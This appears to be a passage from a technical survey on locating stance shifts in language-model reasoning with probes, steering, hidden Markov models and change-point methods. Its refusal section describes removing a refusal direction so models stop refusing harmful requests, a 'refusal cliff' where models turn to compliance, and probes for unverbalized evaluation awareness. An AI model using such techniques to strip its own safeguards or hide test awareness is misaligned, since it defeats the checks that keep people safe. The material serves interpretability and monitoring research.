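Scalena and colleagues smoothed their probe's output much as Datta and colleagues smoothed forced answers. They stopped the model's reasoning only after the probe predicted *final-guess* *k* times in a row. On mathematics problems, *k* = 1 kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens, while *k* = 5 kept 98% and saved 26%. An analyst looking for the exact onset should also keep the unsmoothed series, because a 20-token moving average spreads a sudden jump across all 20 tokens.

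### Steering and the outcome distribution

Zur and colleagues asked whether activations show how uncertain the outcome still is at each token. They used a small model, Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, and measured its outcome distribution with Forking Paths Analysis.

In one question, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the task is to find the percentage profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. When the model wrote "loss" at token 114, the outcome distribution moved sharply from "3% profit" to "3% loss".

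To steer the model back, the researchers sampled 500 responses ending in the target answer and 500 ending in others, and calculated the difference-of-means direction between the two sets. They added this direction to the activations from a chosen token onwards and sampled ten continuations. *Steering success* was the share of continuations that ended in the target answer, minus the share expected without steering. It was fairly high before token 114 and fell to almost zero at that token.

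Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated with the target answer's probability (R = 0.57, both on logarithmic scales). The average correlation over four examples was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is least certain.

The correlation supports the slightly different claim that a model is easier to steer towards an answer that is still reasonably likely. Probability and uncertainty aren't the same, since a model that gives the target answer a 99% probability is also certain. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so much of the correlation could come from the shared drop at token 114. On all four questions, the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten samples, so the result may not hold for questions it finds easy.

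Zur and colleagues took the direction from the token position where it best separated the two groups, with about 80% accuracy. In the book example, this was token 200, near the end of the response, where the text has probably already stated the answer. The direction may therefore partly represent having written "3% profit" rather than being about to choose it.

### The second-model control

In another experiment, Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction:

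KL = Σ_a o_t(a) ln(o_t(a) / p_t(a))

Here o_t is the outcome distribution and p_t is the probe's prediction of it.

A low error wouldn't show that the probe had found anything a reader couldn't infer from the text. If the text says "now we can calculate the loss", a reader can guess that the answer will be a loss. Llama's activations encode the text, so a probe on them could make the same prediction.

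The researchers therefore gave Llama's text to a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained a second probe on Gemma's activations to predict Llama's outcomes. Gemma processes the same text without access to Llama's internal state. At layer 8, the error was 0.11 for the Llama probe and 0.19 for the Gemma probe. Always predicting equal probabilities and always predicting the most common answer gave errors of 1.53 and 0.85, respectively.

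So the text accounts for most of what the Llama probe could predict, and Llama's own activations add something. To illustrate the error sizes, suppose the true split between two answers is 80 to 20. Predicting 50 to 50 gives an error of 0.19, and predicting 58 to 42 gives an error of 0.11.

This experiment used ten algebra questions and one response to each. The held-out tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens, so the probes were never tested on a new question. That makes both errors look small, although the comparison between them is fairer because both probes had the same advantage. Only the averages are available, so we don't know on how many questions Llama's probe had the lower error. All ten would be strong evidence, but seven could easily be chance. Gemma's probe may also have done worse because Gemma is the smaller model and processes text less well.

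In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied a larger version of this control to the related question of whether a model's activations reveal if it will answer correctly. They trained probes on the activations of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, taken as each model processed a question and before it answered. On the full test sets, a probe trained on another model's activations usually predicted correctness about as well as one trained on the model's own.

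However, models tend to succeed on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts Gemma's success also predicts Llama's fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and no consistent advantage for mathematical ones.

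Zur and colleagues used probes to predict, partway through a response, which answer it would reach. The mathematics result doesn't contradict their finding, but it is a reason to repeat their test on more questions, with a second model at least as capable as the first. For stance shifts, the most informative responses would be those where the second model, continuing from the same text, would probably end with a different stance.

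### Refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a difference-of-means direction for refusal in each of several chat models. Removing it from the activations stopped the models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for 11 categories of request and finds that they differ but share a common core. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing a single direction works less reliably in reasoning models.

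Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked refusal across the tokens of a reasoning trace. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples and ran it from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the few tokens that close the trace. In safer models, the score dropped only a little or rose at those tokens. Yin and colleagues call the drop a "refusal cliff" and take it to mean that the model intends to refuse until just before it answers.

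The drop is probably real, since the safer models also close their traces but show no such drop. The meaning of the plateau is less clear. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary chat, so it could have learned to detect harmful subject matter rather than refusal. Its score would then stay high throughout any trace about a harmful request, even one heading towards compliance from the start. The probe was also trained only on the final token of each example, so its scores in the middle of a trace are extrapolations.

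Comparing responses to the same prompt would help settle this. Yamaguchi and colleagues used prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A probe trained on prompts like these couldn't use the topic of the request to tell refusals from answers, because the topic is the same for both.

### Certainty and truthfulness

A certainty probe learns to measure how confident the text sounds if it is trained on labels for hedging, and how likely the model is to be right if it is trained on labels for whether answers are correct. The probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens are a third signal. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) finds that how well these probabilities predict accuracy depends on whether the task is to pick the best of several responses to one question or to tell easy questions from hard ones.

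A certainty reading is more trustworthy once the claim is complete. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the activations behind a model's stated confidence. It found richer information about confidence just after the answer than just before it, and changing the activations affected the stated confidence only after the answer. A rise in certainty across the answer may therefore only reflect when the model evaluates what it wrote.

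For truthfulness, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes linear probes trained to flag invented names and other entities as the model writes them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method based on the model's uncertainty. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds that the first token of a hallucination is much easier to detect than the later ones. This helps locate where a hallucination starts, but a falling score afterward doesn't mean the response has become truthful again. Heavy smoothing of the scores could also remove the only clear signal.

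In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation to the model, pausing after each turn to ask it questions. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, and they added up these differences to get a margin. A negative margin means that the false answers scored as truer overall.

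After a conversation in which the model appeared to endorse the spiritual power of chakras, the margin was negative for questions about chakras but hardly changed for basic science questions. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues tested an obvious explanation for the flip, that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give. They used an "opposite day" prompt, which told the model to answer everything wrongly. A probe trained without that prompt flipped when they used the prompt. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by what is actually true, and the resulting probe still flipped in the conversations.

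This is a problem for lie detection, but less of one for tracking stance. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the score moved back and forth as each side spoke. The probe seems to follow the position the current speaker would defend, which is close to what stance means here. But these shifts occurred between turns, and the readings came from added questions, so it remains to be shown that the same probe would locate a shift within one response.

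### When the probe moves for another reason

A probe may be detecting only the words the model has written or is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe for when Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer a factual question. The ten tokens the probe's direction promoted most were all versions of "as". The model nearly always declines with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023...", so the probe was detecting that opening, not a general sense of what the model knows.

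The basic check is to compare the probe with a simple classifier trained on the text itself. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this for probes that track whether files are locked. The probes reached 79% accuracy and a classifier using only word frequencies reached 77%, a difference small enough to be chance. Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did.

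A text classifier used as a baseline for a probe has to see everything the model has seen up to the token being probed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a text classifier only modestly before the reasoning and by much more after it, which the paper attributes to information that forms during reasoning. But the classifier read only the prompt, so the probe's extra information could simply be in the words of the reasoning. The reverse mistake, giving the classifier only the reasoning, is possible in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), where a probe recovers which answer a hint suggested from reasoning traces that never mention the hint. The words of the trace can't explain this result, but the prompt could, because it contained the hint.

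Another check is to delete the sentences that state an answer, run the model on the shortened text, and read the probe again. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) deleted such sentences from reasoning text, then had a model answer from what remained. On one set of logic questions, accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, so the remaining text still contained plenty of clues to the answer. Deleting answers is therefore a weaker check than a text classifier or a second model.

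If models usually reverse their stance late in a response, a probe can score well by measuring how far along the response is. Its output would then rise over every response, including those where the stance never changes. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* tested for this by training a classifier on position alone. Position predicted some kinds of reasoning step quite well, especially the final answer, but the activation probe did better on every kind.

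*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter test. It shuffles the labels among activations from the same position and trains a new probe on them. Each position keeps its success rate, so the new probe can learn only how success varies with position. If the real probe has an AUC of 0.80 and the shuffled one 0.72, position explains most of the result. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares sentence-level probes against a longer list of surface features, including the length of a step, how many numbers it contains and how much it repeats earlier steps.

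A probe can learn the topic of a request instead of the model's response to it, as the refusal examples show. Training on different outcomes for the same prompt removes most of this problem, but the topic can also change within a response. For example, a refusal score might rise when a chemistry answer reaches a dangerous reagent, whether or not the model is about to refuse. To test this, the analyst can score responses that discuss the reagent and continue to comply. If the score rises just as much in those, the probe is detecting the topic rather than an upcoming refusal.

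A probe that works on one dataset can fail on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested directions meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test. One direction had an AUC of 0.93 on one benchmark but was worse than guessing on a collection of real user conversations. Its median AUC over four datasets was 0.49. To check for this problem, researchers can label some responses from every dataset on which the probe will run and report the results for each dataset separately.

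A probe can lose accuracy without drifting. The accuracy of Goodfire's DeepSeek-R1 probe was 88% on general-knowledge questions and 68% on GPQA, but forced answers were also much less accurate early in the GPQA traces. On hard questions, the model often hasn't settled on an answer yet, so there is none for a probe to read. Another check is to use fixed reference questions, such as Lampinen and colleagues' basic science questions. If the probe's scores for these change during a response, its scale has probably changed too.

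Quotation could mislead a probe. A model that consistently treats Canberra as the capital might write "Many people assume that the capital is Sydney", and the probe's score could shift toward Sydney for the length of that sentence. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that framing matters. The score swung widely when the model played both sides of an argument, but moved much less after science fiction stories that the conversation clearly presented as fiction.

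To test for this, the analyst can write pairs of continuations that differ only in whether the response asserts a claim or attributes it to someone else. The probe's reading should change for the assertion and stay roughly level for the attribution. In a real response, the analyst can compare the probe's reading with continuations sampled from just after the quotation. If nearly all of them still end with Canberra as the answer, the quotation caused the jump and the response's stance did not change.

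## Inferring phases with hidden Markov models

A single code or probe reading is weak evidence of a new phase, because a response can hedge once without wavering or include a firm sentence during a long stretch of doubt. A hidden Markov model infers unobserved phases, called *hidden states*. These usually last for several sentences, so the model combines evidence from neighbouring sentences to infer them. Unlike a lag-sequential analysis, it estimates the phase of every sentence in a particular response.

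### The three sets of probabilities

A hidden Markov model has three sets of parameters: the probability of starting in each state, the *transition probability* T_ij of moving from state i to state j from one sentence to the next, and the *emission probability* e_j(x) that a sentence in state j has code x. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each sentence's code depends only on that sentence's state.

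For the Sydney response, suppose there are two states, *committed* and *wavering*. The response starts out committed with probability 0.9, and at each new sentence it stays in its current state with probability 0.9. These are invented emission probabilities:

| | Assert | Hedge | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Wavering | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

*Filtering* calculates the probability of each state from the codes so far:

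f_t(j) ∝ e_j(x_t) Σ_i f_{t−1}(i) T_ij

The sum predicts the state before the new code is known, and the emission probability then updates that prediction. After sentence 2, the probability of wavering is 0.05. Allowing for a possible switch raises it to 0.14 for sentence 3. That sentence is a hedge, so wavering gets a weight of 0.14 × 0.50 ≈ 0.07 and committed gets 0.86 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives wavering a probability of 0.36.

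*Smoothing* also uses the later codes. A second pass, from the end of the response to the start, computes the probability of the codes after sentence t given each possible state at t. Smoothing then multiplies this by the filtered probability. The *Viterbi path* is the single most probable sequence of states for the whole response.

| | Code | Wavering, filtered | Wavering, smoothed | Viterbi path |
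|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assert | 0.04 | 0.07 | committed |
| 2 | assert | 0.05 | 0.23 | committed |
| 3 | hedge | 0.36 | 0.66 | wavering |
| 4 | hedge | 0.68 | 0.77 | wavering |
| 5 | reverse | 0.88 | 0.77 | wavering |
| 6 | assert | 0.60 | 0.60 | wavering |

The filtered probability passes one half at sentence 4, one sentence after the hedging starts. Smoothing and the Viterbi path both place the change at sentence 3, but a live monitor can't use them without waiting for more text.

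The state represents how firm the response is, not which city it names. Wavering is most probable at sentence 5, "No, the capital is Canberra", even though the sentence is firm, because reversals count as a sign of wavering in the emission table. To track the answer, an analyst could include the city in each code and use a separate committed state for each city.

The Viterbi path looks more certain than it is. Here it has a probability of only 31%, and the path that stays committed throughout has 17%. If the response had a seventh sentence that was another assertion, the all-committed path would become the most probable one, and the wavering phase would disappear from the result. The smoothed probabilities of wavering for sentences 3 to 5 would still be 0.60, 0.70 and 0.67. The smoothed probabilities are therefore worth reporting along with any Viterbi path.

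### Learning the probabilities from data

In practice, the analyst has to estimate all these probabilities, usually by *expectation-maximization* (called the Baum–Welch algorithm for this model). The algorithm starts from a guess and calculates the smoothed probabilities under it. It then uses them as fractional counts to re-estimate all the model's probabilities, and repeats both steps with the new estimates.

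In the example, the smoothed probabilities of wavering add up to an expected 3.10 wavering sentences, and the two hedges contribute 1.43 of that total. The estimated probability that a wavering sentence is a hedge therefore falls from 0.50 to 1.43 / 3.10 ≈ 0.46. Each round's estimates fit the data at least as well as the previous round's, but the process can settle on a suboptimal solution, so analysts run it from several starting guesses.

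One response is not enough to fit the model. Even this small example has seven free probabilities and only six codes. Researchers usually estimate the probabilities from many responses, then use them to decode each response separately.

### Clinics and therapy sessions

Popov, Ellis-Robinson and Humphris (2019), in *Modelling reassurances of clinicians with hidden Markov models*, studied 483 reassurances that two radiographers gave to breast cancer patients in 44 consultations. Coders classed each one as *cognitive* if it gave information, or *affective* if it told the patient not to worry. The fitted model had two states, one in which 21% of reassurances were cognitive and one in which 78% were. The probabilities of staying in these states from one reassurance to the next were 0.735 and 0.831, so the states lasted about four and six reassurances on average. Popov and colleagues stress that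 the states are only stretches in which one type of reassurance is more likely, not moods or mental states.

*Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models* (Lim, Jung and Kim, 2025) tracks something closer to stance. In a motivational interview, a counsellor tries to draw out a client's own reasons for changing a habit. GPT-4o scored each client utterance in 40 demonstration interviews from −5 (against change) to +5 (towards it), using only the conversation up to that point. The researchers fitted a three-state hidden Markov model to the scores and used each state's average score to name it *towards change*, *non-determined* or *away from change*. Clients in the 10 poor interviews tended to get stuck in the *away from change* state, whereas those in the 30 good ones moved between states more freely.

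The result depended heavily on the scorer. GPT-4o's classification of the utterances agreed with expert labels at a kappa of 0.53. When Gemma 7B did the scoring, kappa was 0.15, and the average scores of the three states were no longer in a sensible order. A hidden Markov model can smooth over occasional wrong labels, but it will still find states when the labels are unreliable overall.

The interviews were too short to fit separately, so Lim and colleagues combined them into groups of seven and predicted each group's quality from its transition probabilities. Accuracy was 86% with equal numbers of good and poor groups. However, they drew 30 poor groups from the same 10 interviews, so any two of those groups shared at least four interviews, and the test data largely repeated the training data.

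Some researchers restrict which transitions are possible. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* uses a model in which a conversation can move only from one stage to the next, in a fixed order. *Analyzing Dyadic Sequence Data* describes a model of couples dealing with stress in which they can't leave the "solved" state once they enter it. A restriction like this could suit refusals if the model never resumes helping after it refuses. It would be wrong for answer thrashing, where the model returns to an answer it had dropped.

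### From codes to activations

The observations can also be numbers. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) gives the standard version, in which each state k produces observations from a normal distribution with its own mean:

x_t | s_t = k ~ N(μ_k, Σ_k)

If the observations are probe outputs, one state might have a mean of 0.9 for "Sydney" and another a mean of 0.1. This works well for sudden changes, but a slow decline from 0.9 to 0.1 fits neither state, and the HMM will place the change where the values become closer to the second mean.

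A *switching linear dynamical system* gives each state, or *regime*, a rule for how the numbers change from one sentence to the next:

P(s_{t+1} = j | s_t = i) = T_ij

z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + ε_t, with ε_t ~ N(0, Σ_{s_t})

Here z_t is the vector for sentence t, A and b are the current regime's matrix and constant, and ε is noise. Suppose z is a single number, the probe's probability of "Sydney", and one regime has A = 0.5 and b = 0.05. Starting from 0.9, this regime produces 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The whole decline belongs to one regime, which begins while the reading is still 0.9. This property is attractive for finding an onset, because the reading starts to move before it crosses any threshold.

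### Four regimes in a 40-dimensional projection

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, applied this to the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence. They collected about 9,800 traces from eight models. Because the activations have thousands of dimensions, they kept the 40 directions in which the data varied most, which held about half of the variance. Their equation is

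h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_{s_t} Vᵀh_t + b_{s_t}) + ε_t

Vᵀ reduces the activation h_t to 40 numbers, M and b determine how the current regime changes them, and V converts the change back to the full size. The reduction discards half of the variance, so the regimes can't capture anything in that half. The directions with the most variance may well reflect the subject of the text, and the discarded half could include stance.

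To find the regimes, Carson and Reisizadeh first predicted each activation from the previous one with a single linear rule. They then clustered the errors, and standard criteria favoured four clusters. The four-regime model explained about 68% of the variance in held-out activations (R² = 0.68), compared with 51% for the single rule. In a separate comparison where both models used the 40 dimensions, R² was 0.74 with four regimes and 0.58 with one.

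Switching between rules seems to help, but two details make the gain hard to interpret. The prediction formula is meant to use only the sentences so far, yet according to the paper, the regime probabilities came from forward–backward inference, which normally uses later sentences too. If it did so here, the predictions drew on the activation they were supposed to predict. The traces were also very short, with roughly four transitions each (about 40,000 across 9,800 traces), which leaves little room for a phase to begin, continue and end.

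Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes could be systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops. These names are their interpretation, and they don't report comparing them with sentence labels.

Their second experiment has more to do with stance. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reason about twelve themes of misinformation, in about 3,000 traces of around 50 sentences, and inserted misleading prompts at chosen steps in some of them. At each step they also asked the model whether the false claim was true, and calculated a belief score:

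belief = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

Most traces either stayed near 0 or moved sharply towards 1. A model with three regimes (factual, transitional and misinformed reasoning) predicted whether the final score would be above one half with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for the simpler methods, so the size of the improvement is unclear. For example, the single linear rule's R² for Llama is about 0.45 in the text but 0.35 in the table.

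A belief score at every step could independently validate a regime. But predicting the final score is easier than locating the change, and Carson and Reisizadeh don't report how many sentences separated a regime switch from the corresponding jump in belief. The inserted prompts caused the shifts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the regimes would detect a shift that occurs without such a prompt.

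### What reasoning training changes

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (July 2026) fits switching systems to pairs of models, one ordinary and one trained for reasoning. It also takes one activation per sentence, but compresses it with a network trained to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. The table shows the probability of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next, averaged over four datasets.

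| Model family | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 32B | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Persistence hardly changed in two of the four families, although the paper's title refers to persistent states. One reason is that the reasoning models also used more regimes (an effective 5.8 compared with 3.0 for the 14B pair), so their responses had more boundaries to cross. The researchers therefore ran another comparison with five regimes for every model, using only problems that both members of a pair had solved. The average stretch in one regime then rose from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences for the 14B pair and from 2.2 to 4.7 for the 1.5B pair. This is better evidence, but reasoning models usually write much longer traces, so a phase that fills the same share of a trace would contain more sentences.

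Training a network to make neighbouring sentences similar could create persistence by itself. To check this, the researchers trained it on randomly chosen pairs of sentences from the same trace, and the reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also shuffled the sentences within each trace, which shortened the stretches. Before shuffling, the switching model predicted slightly better than a single linear rule, and afterwards it predicted worse.

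The shuffling test shows that order matters, but not that there are separate phases, because activations that drifted smoothly from the start of a trace to the end would also lose their persistence when shuffled. A gain over a single rule would be evidence for separate phases, but the gain was small. On two mathematics datasets, R² rose by 0.035 to 0.116, and the gain was smaller for the reasoning model in all six pairs.

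The researchers also steered ordinary models towards the transitions typical of their reasoning counterparts. They tested this on problems that the ordinary model had failed in all eight attempts, and with steering it solved between 22% and 60% of them in eight new attempts. The baseline is zero only because of how they selected the problems. The model would probably have solved some of them in eight new attempts without steering, so the true effect is smaller than it looks.

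### Tracking the modes as the model writes

In the last two studies, the activations are known and only the regime is hidden. If the vector z is also hidden, exact filtering soon becomes impossible, because the estimate of z depends on the whole sequence of past regimes. With three regimes and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. A *particle filter* tracks a random sample of them and keeps only those that fit the observations well.

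*Reasoning as a Dynamical System* (Abbas) uses a particle filter with three modes, *normal*, *insight* and *backtrack*. The observations are scores from a process reward model, a separate model that rates each reasoning step. On the GSM8K word problems, the filter separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.850, comparable to strong existing methods. Its probabilities were much better calibrated than those from averaging the scores, with an average error of 0.111 compared with 0.305. It also classified solutions with an average of 12% of the steps remaining, without losing accuracy.

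Good calibration matters for a monitor that must decide when to intervene. But these results are about whether the solution is correct, and a filter could predict that well even if its *backtrack* mode didn't match the sentences where the model backtracks. A response can also change its stance from one wrong answer to another while the step scores stay low.

### Observed categories and hidden regimes in PRISM

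*PRISM* also uses the word "regime", but its hidden regimes mostly describe how the activation changes from layer to layer within one step of a trace. A model judge first assigns each step to setup, computation, verification or final answer, and PRISM counts the transitions between these visible categories. A "bridge matrix" links the regime in the last layer of one step to the category and first-layer regime of the next.

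The visible categories are more useful for studying stance. A verification step was followed by another one 43.8% of the time. This rate was 4.5 percentage points higher in incorrect traces than in correct ones, and the paper describes failed traces as trapped in verification loops. That description is strong for such a small difference, since around a rate of 43.8%, an extra 4.5 points lengthens the average run of verification from about 1.7 steps to 1.9.

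Traces with at least 100 steps that ended in a wrong answer typically first reached the final-answer category 28% of the way through, then returned to it eight times. The model could be changing its answer repeatedly, or checking the same answer and repeating it. The categories don't distinguish these two cases, but recording the answer at each visit would.

### Choosing the number of states

More states always fit the data at least as well, so analysts use a criterion that penalizes the extra parameters. The two most common are

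AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. The lowest value wins. BIC has the heavier penalty once there are at least eight observations.

The criterion used to choose the number of states can determine whether the analysis finds any phases. Popov and colleagues used AIC, which was 659.9 for one state, 649.4 for two and 653.1 for three, so they chose two. Calculating BIC from their published likelihoods, with n as the number of reassurances (483), gives 664.1, 666.1 and 690.7, which slightly favours one state and therefore no hidden phases. If n is the number of consultations instead, BIC also favours two states.

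With plenty of data, the criteria can select more states than anyone can interpret. *Refining our understanding of depressive states and state transitions* tried up to 16 states on questionnaire answers from therapy patients. BIC selected 14, but several differed only in severity, so the researchers interpreted a model with seven instead. For stance, a 14-state model might split hedging into five degrees, and each move between them would then count as a new phase. A sensible check is whether the main onsets stay in the same place when the number of states changes by one or two.

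Too many states can also make phases look shorter than they are. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* proves that splitting one state into identical copies leaves the fit unchanged but lowers the measured persistence. Suppose the model splits *wavering*, which has a stay probability of 0.9, into two copies and picks between them at random at each sentence. Each copy then has a stay probability of 0.45, and the average stretch in one state falls from 10 sentences to 1.8 for the same text.

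The state numbers are arbitrary too. State 1 may be *wavering* in one run and *committed* in the next, with the same fit. This *label switching* makes it meaningless to average the results for "state 1" over runs. Analysts can avoid this problem by ordering the states by something observable, such as their hedge rate, or by matching similar states across runs.

### How long phases last

A fixed stay probability implies a particular distribution of phase lengths. With a stay probability of 0.9, the probability that a phase lasts exactly d sentences is

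P(d) = 0.9^(d−1) × 0.1

The average phase length is 10 sentences, but the most probable length is always one. This *geometric* distribution is unrealistic if, for example, a language model usually takes four or five sentences to check a result. The fitted hidden Markov model will then tend to infer too many very short phases. A *hidden semi-Markov model* fixes this by estimating the distribution of lengths directly. *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Conversation Structure* (2022) mentions one that other researchers used to align the sections of privacy policies.

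Some evidence suggests that the simple assumption fails for reasoning. In PRISM, BIC favoured a model in which the next category depends on the previous two steps rather than one. The July 2026 study found the opposite for its hidden regimes in most of its runs with reasoning models, so the assumption is worth testing on each new dataset.

### States that follow position or topic

The phases that a hidden Markov model finds in a response may be real but unrelated to stance. Most responses start by setting up the problem and end with an answer, and the hidden Markov model will readily detect those stages.

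Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, show how easily this happens. They sorted reasoning steps into five clusters, named the clusters by reading the steps, and supported the names by showing that the clusters occur at different average positions. But they described each step by the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that each step can add to but not subtract from. These eigenvalues can't fall as the response gets longer, so the clusters partly reflect how much text has come before. The names don't fit the order well either. In one set of traces, "scenario description" came fourth on average, after "answer synthesis".

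To test whether the states reflect the structure of a response, the analyst can fit the hidden Markov model to responses that shift, then use it to decode responses to similar questions that keep one answer throughout. If both groups switch states at about the same relative position, the states reflect structure. To test whether they reflect topic, the analyst can compare responses to the same prompt that end with different stances, as with probes.

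### Checking the names against people's labels

*Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data* had this problem with a two-state model of people's posts. Fitting the model doesn't ensure that either state corresponds to depression, so the researchers checked whether the two states differed in the same ways as posts from depressed and healthy people. *The occurrence of a particular state is a predictor of successful travel* went further with 30 conversations between travel agents and customers. Two coders who didn't know the study's hypotheses classified what the speakers said, and the researchers measured how closely each hidden state's frequency followed each type of content.

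No study that named regimes in language-model activations used human labels of stance to do so. The July 2026 study came closest to labelling the text. It defined a set of reasoning stages and used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to assign them to sentences. In the 1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences labelled as managing uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as self-checking. This regime may correspond to *wavering*, but the figures don't establish that because they don't give the share of its own sentences that express uncertainty. For example, a regime could cover 40 of a trace's 100 sentences, including 8 of the 10 that express uncertainty. It would then contain 80% of the uncertain sentences, but four-fifths of its own sentences would express no uncertainty.

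To check the decoded states properly, annotators would mark the position and firmness of each sentence without seeing those states. The analyst would then pair the onsets in their annotations with the decoded switches, as for two annotators, and count the matches. To estimate how many matches to expect by chance, the analyst would shift each response's decoded switches by a random number of sentences, wrapping around at the end, and count again.

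## Locating the shift with change-point methods

A hidden Markov model needs many responses to learn what its states look like. Change-point detection can look for the position where a single series of numbers changes, whether or not similar phases occur elsewhere.

Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, trace these methods back to factory quality control in the 1950s. They distinguish *offline* methods, which analyse a complete series, from *online* methods, which are designed to detect a change as soon as it happens. An offline method suits finished responses, because the sentences after a shift help to locate it. A monitor that may have to interrupt the model needs an online method, which involves a trade-off between late alarms and false ones.

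The examples below use the probe's readings for "Sydney" in the six-sentence response: 0.92, 0.88, 0.70, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.05.

### Splitting a finished response

The simplest offline method divides the series into segments and gives each segment its own mean. It measures the error of a division by summing the squared distances between the readings and their segment means. This is equivalent to assuming normally distributed noise with constant variance, as *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) explains.

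| Number of changes | Best places to start a new segment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.730 |
| 1 | sentence 4 | 0.077 |
| 2 | sentences 4 and 5 | 0.030 |
| 3 | sentences 3, 4 and 5 | 0.003 |

More changes never raise the cost, and it reaches zero when every sentence is its own segment. Minimizing the cost alone therefore finds too many changes. The usual remedy, according to *Change Point Detection by Cross-Entropy Maximization* (2020), is a penalty β for each change:

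total = cost of the segments + β × (number of changes)

The best division has three changes with β = 0.02, a single change at sentence 4 with β from about 0.05 to 0.65, and no changes with β above 0.65. A common choice is β = 2σ² ln n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of readings. For σ = 0.2, this comes to 0.14. Trying a range of penalties is useful because a change that appears across a wide range, as this one does, is less likely to be noise.

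A long response can be divided in too many ways to try each one, but dynamic programming can find the best division without trying them all. *Binary segmentation* is a faster approximation that finds the best single split, then looks for further splits on each side of it.

In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the sentences where authorship switches between a person and a model. Their authorship scores are noisier for short sentences, so they weight each score by sentence length or by the inverse of its estimated variance. The same weighting would suit a stance probe that averages its readings over the tokens in each sentence.

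### Breakpoints in group conversation

Statistical discourse analysis, a method from research on human interaction, is a close precedent for locating a stance shift. For *Flowing toward correct contributions during group problem solving*, Chiu (2008) filmed 20 groups of four students working out how long a helicopter would take to catch a cruise ship. Coders recorded whether each of the 2,951 analyzed turns of talk contributed a correct new idea.

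For each group, Chiu tried every possible placement of zero to five breakpoints in a model that also let each turn depend on the one before it, and kept the version with the lowest BIC. Chiu found 52 breakpoints in 17 of the groups, then read the transcripts to see what had happened at each one. At 26 of them, the group had moved between the task and other talk. Another 14 followed an insight, and 12 followed a critical error. In one group, correct ideas became frequent at turn 67, when a student drew a diagram of the ship and the helicopter. In another, correct ideas became rare after a student insisted on a wrong division at turn 95.

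A breakpoint shows where the coded outcome changes, which may not be where the conversation changes direction. One group of students was chatting about holidays until one of them asked a question about the problem at turn 4. Chiu's method put the breakpoint at turn 7, where the first correct idea appeared. Chiu points out that coding whether students were on task would have put it at turn 4. Similarly, coding a model's response for hedges can place the shift at a different sentence than coding it for the answers it names.

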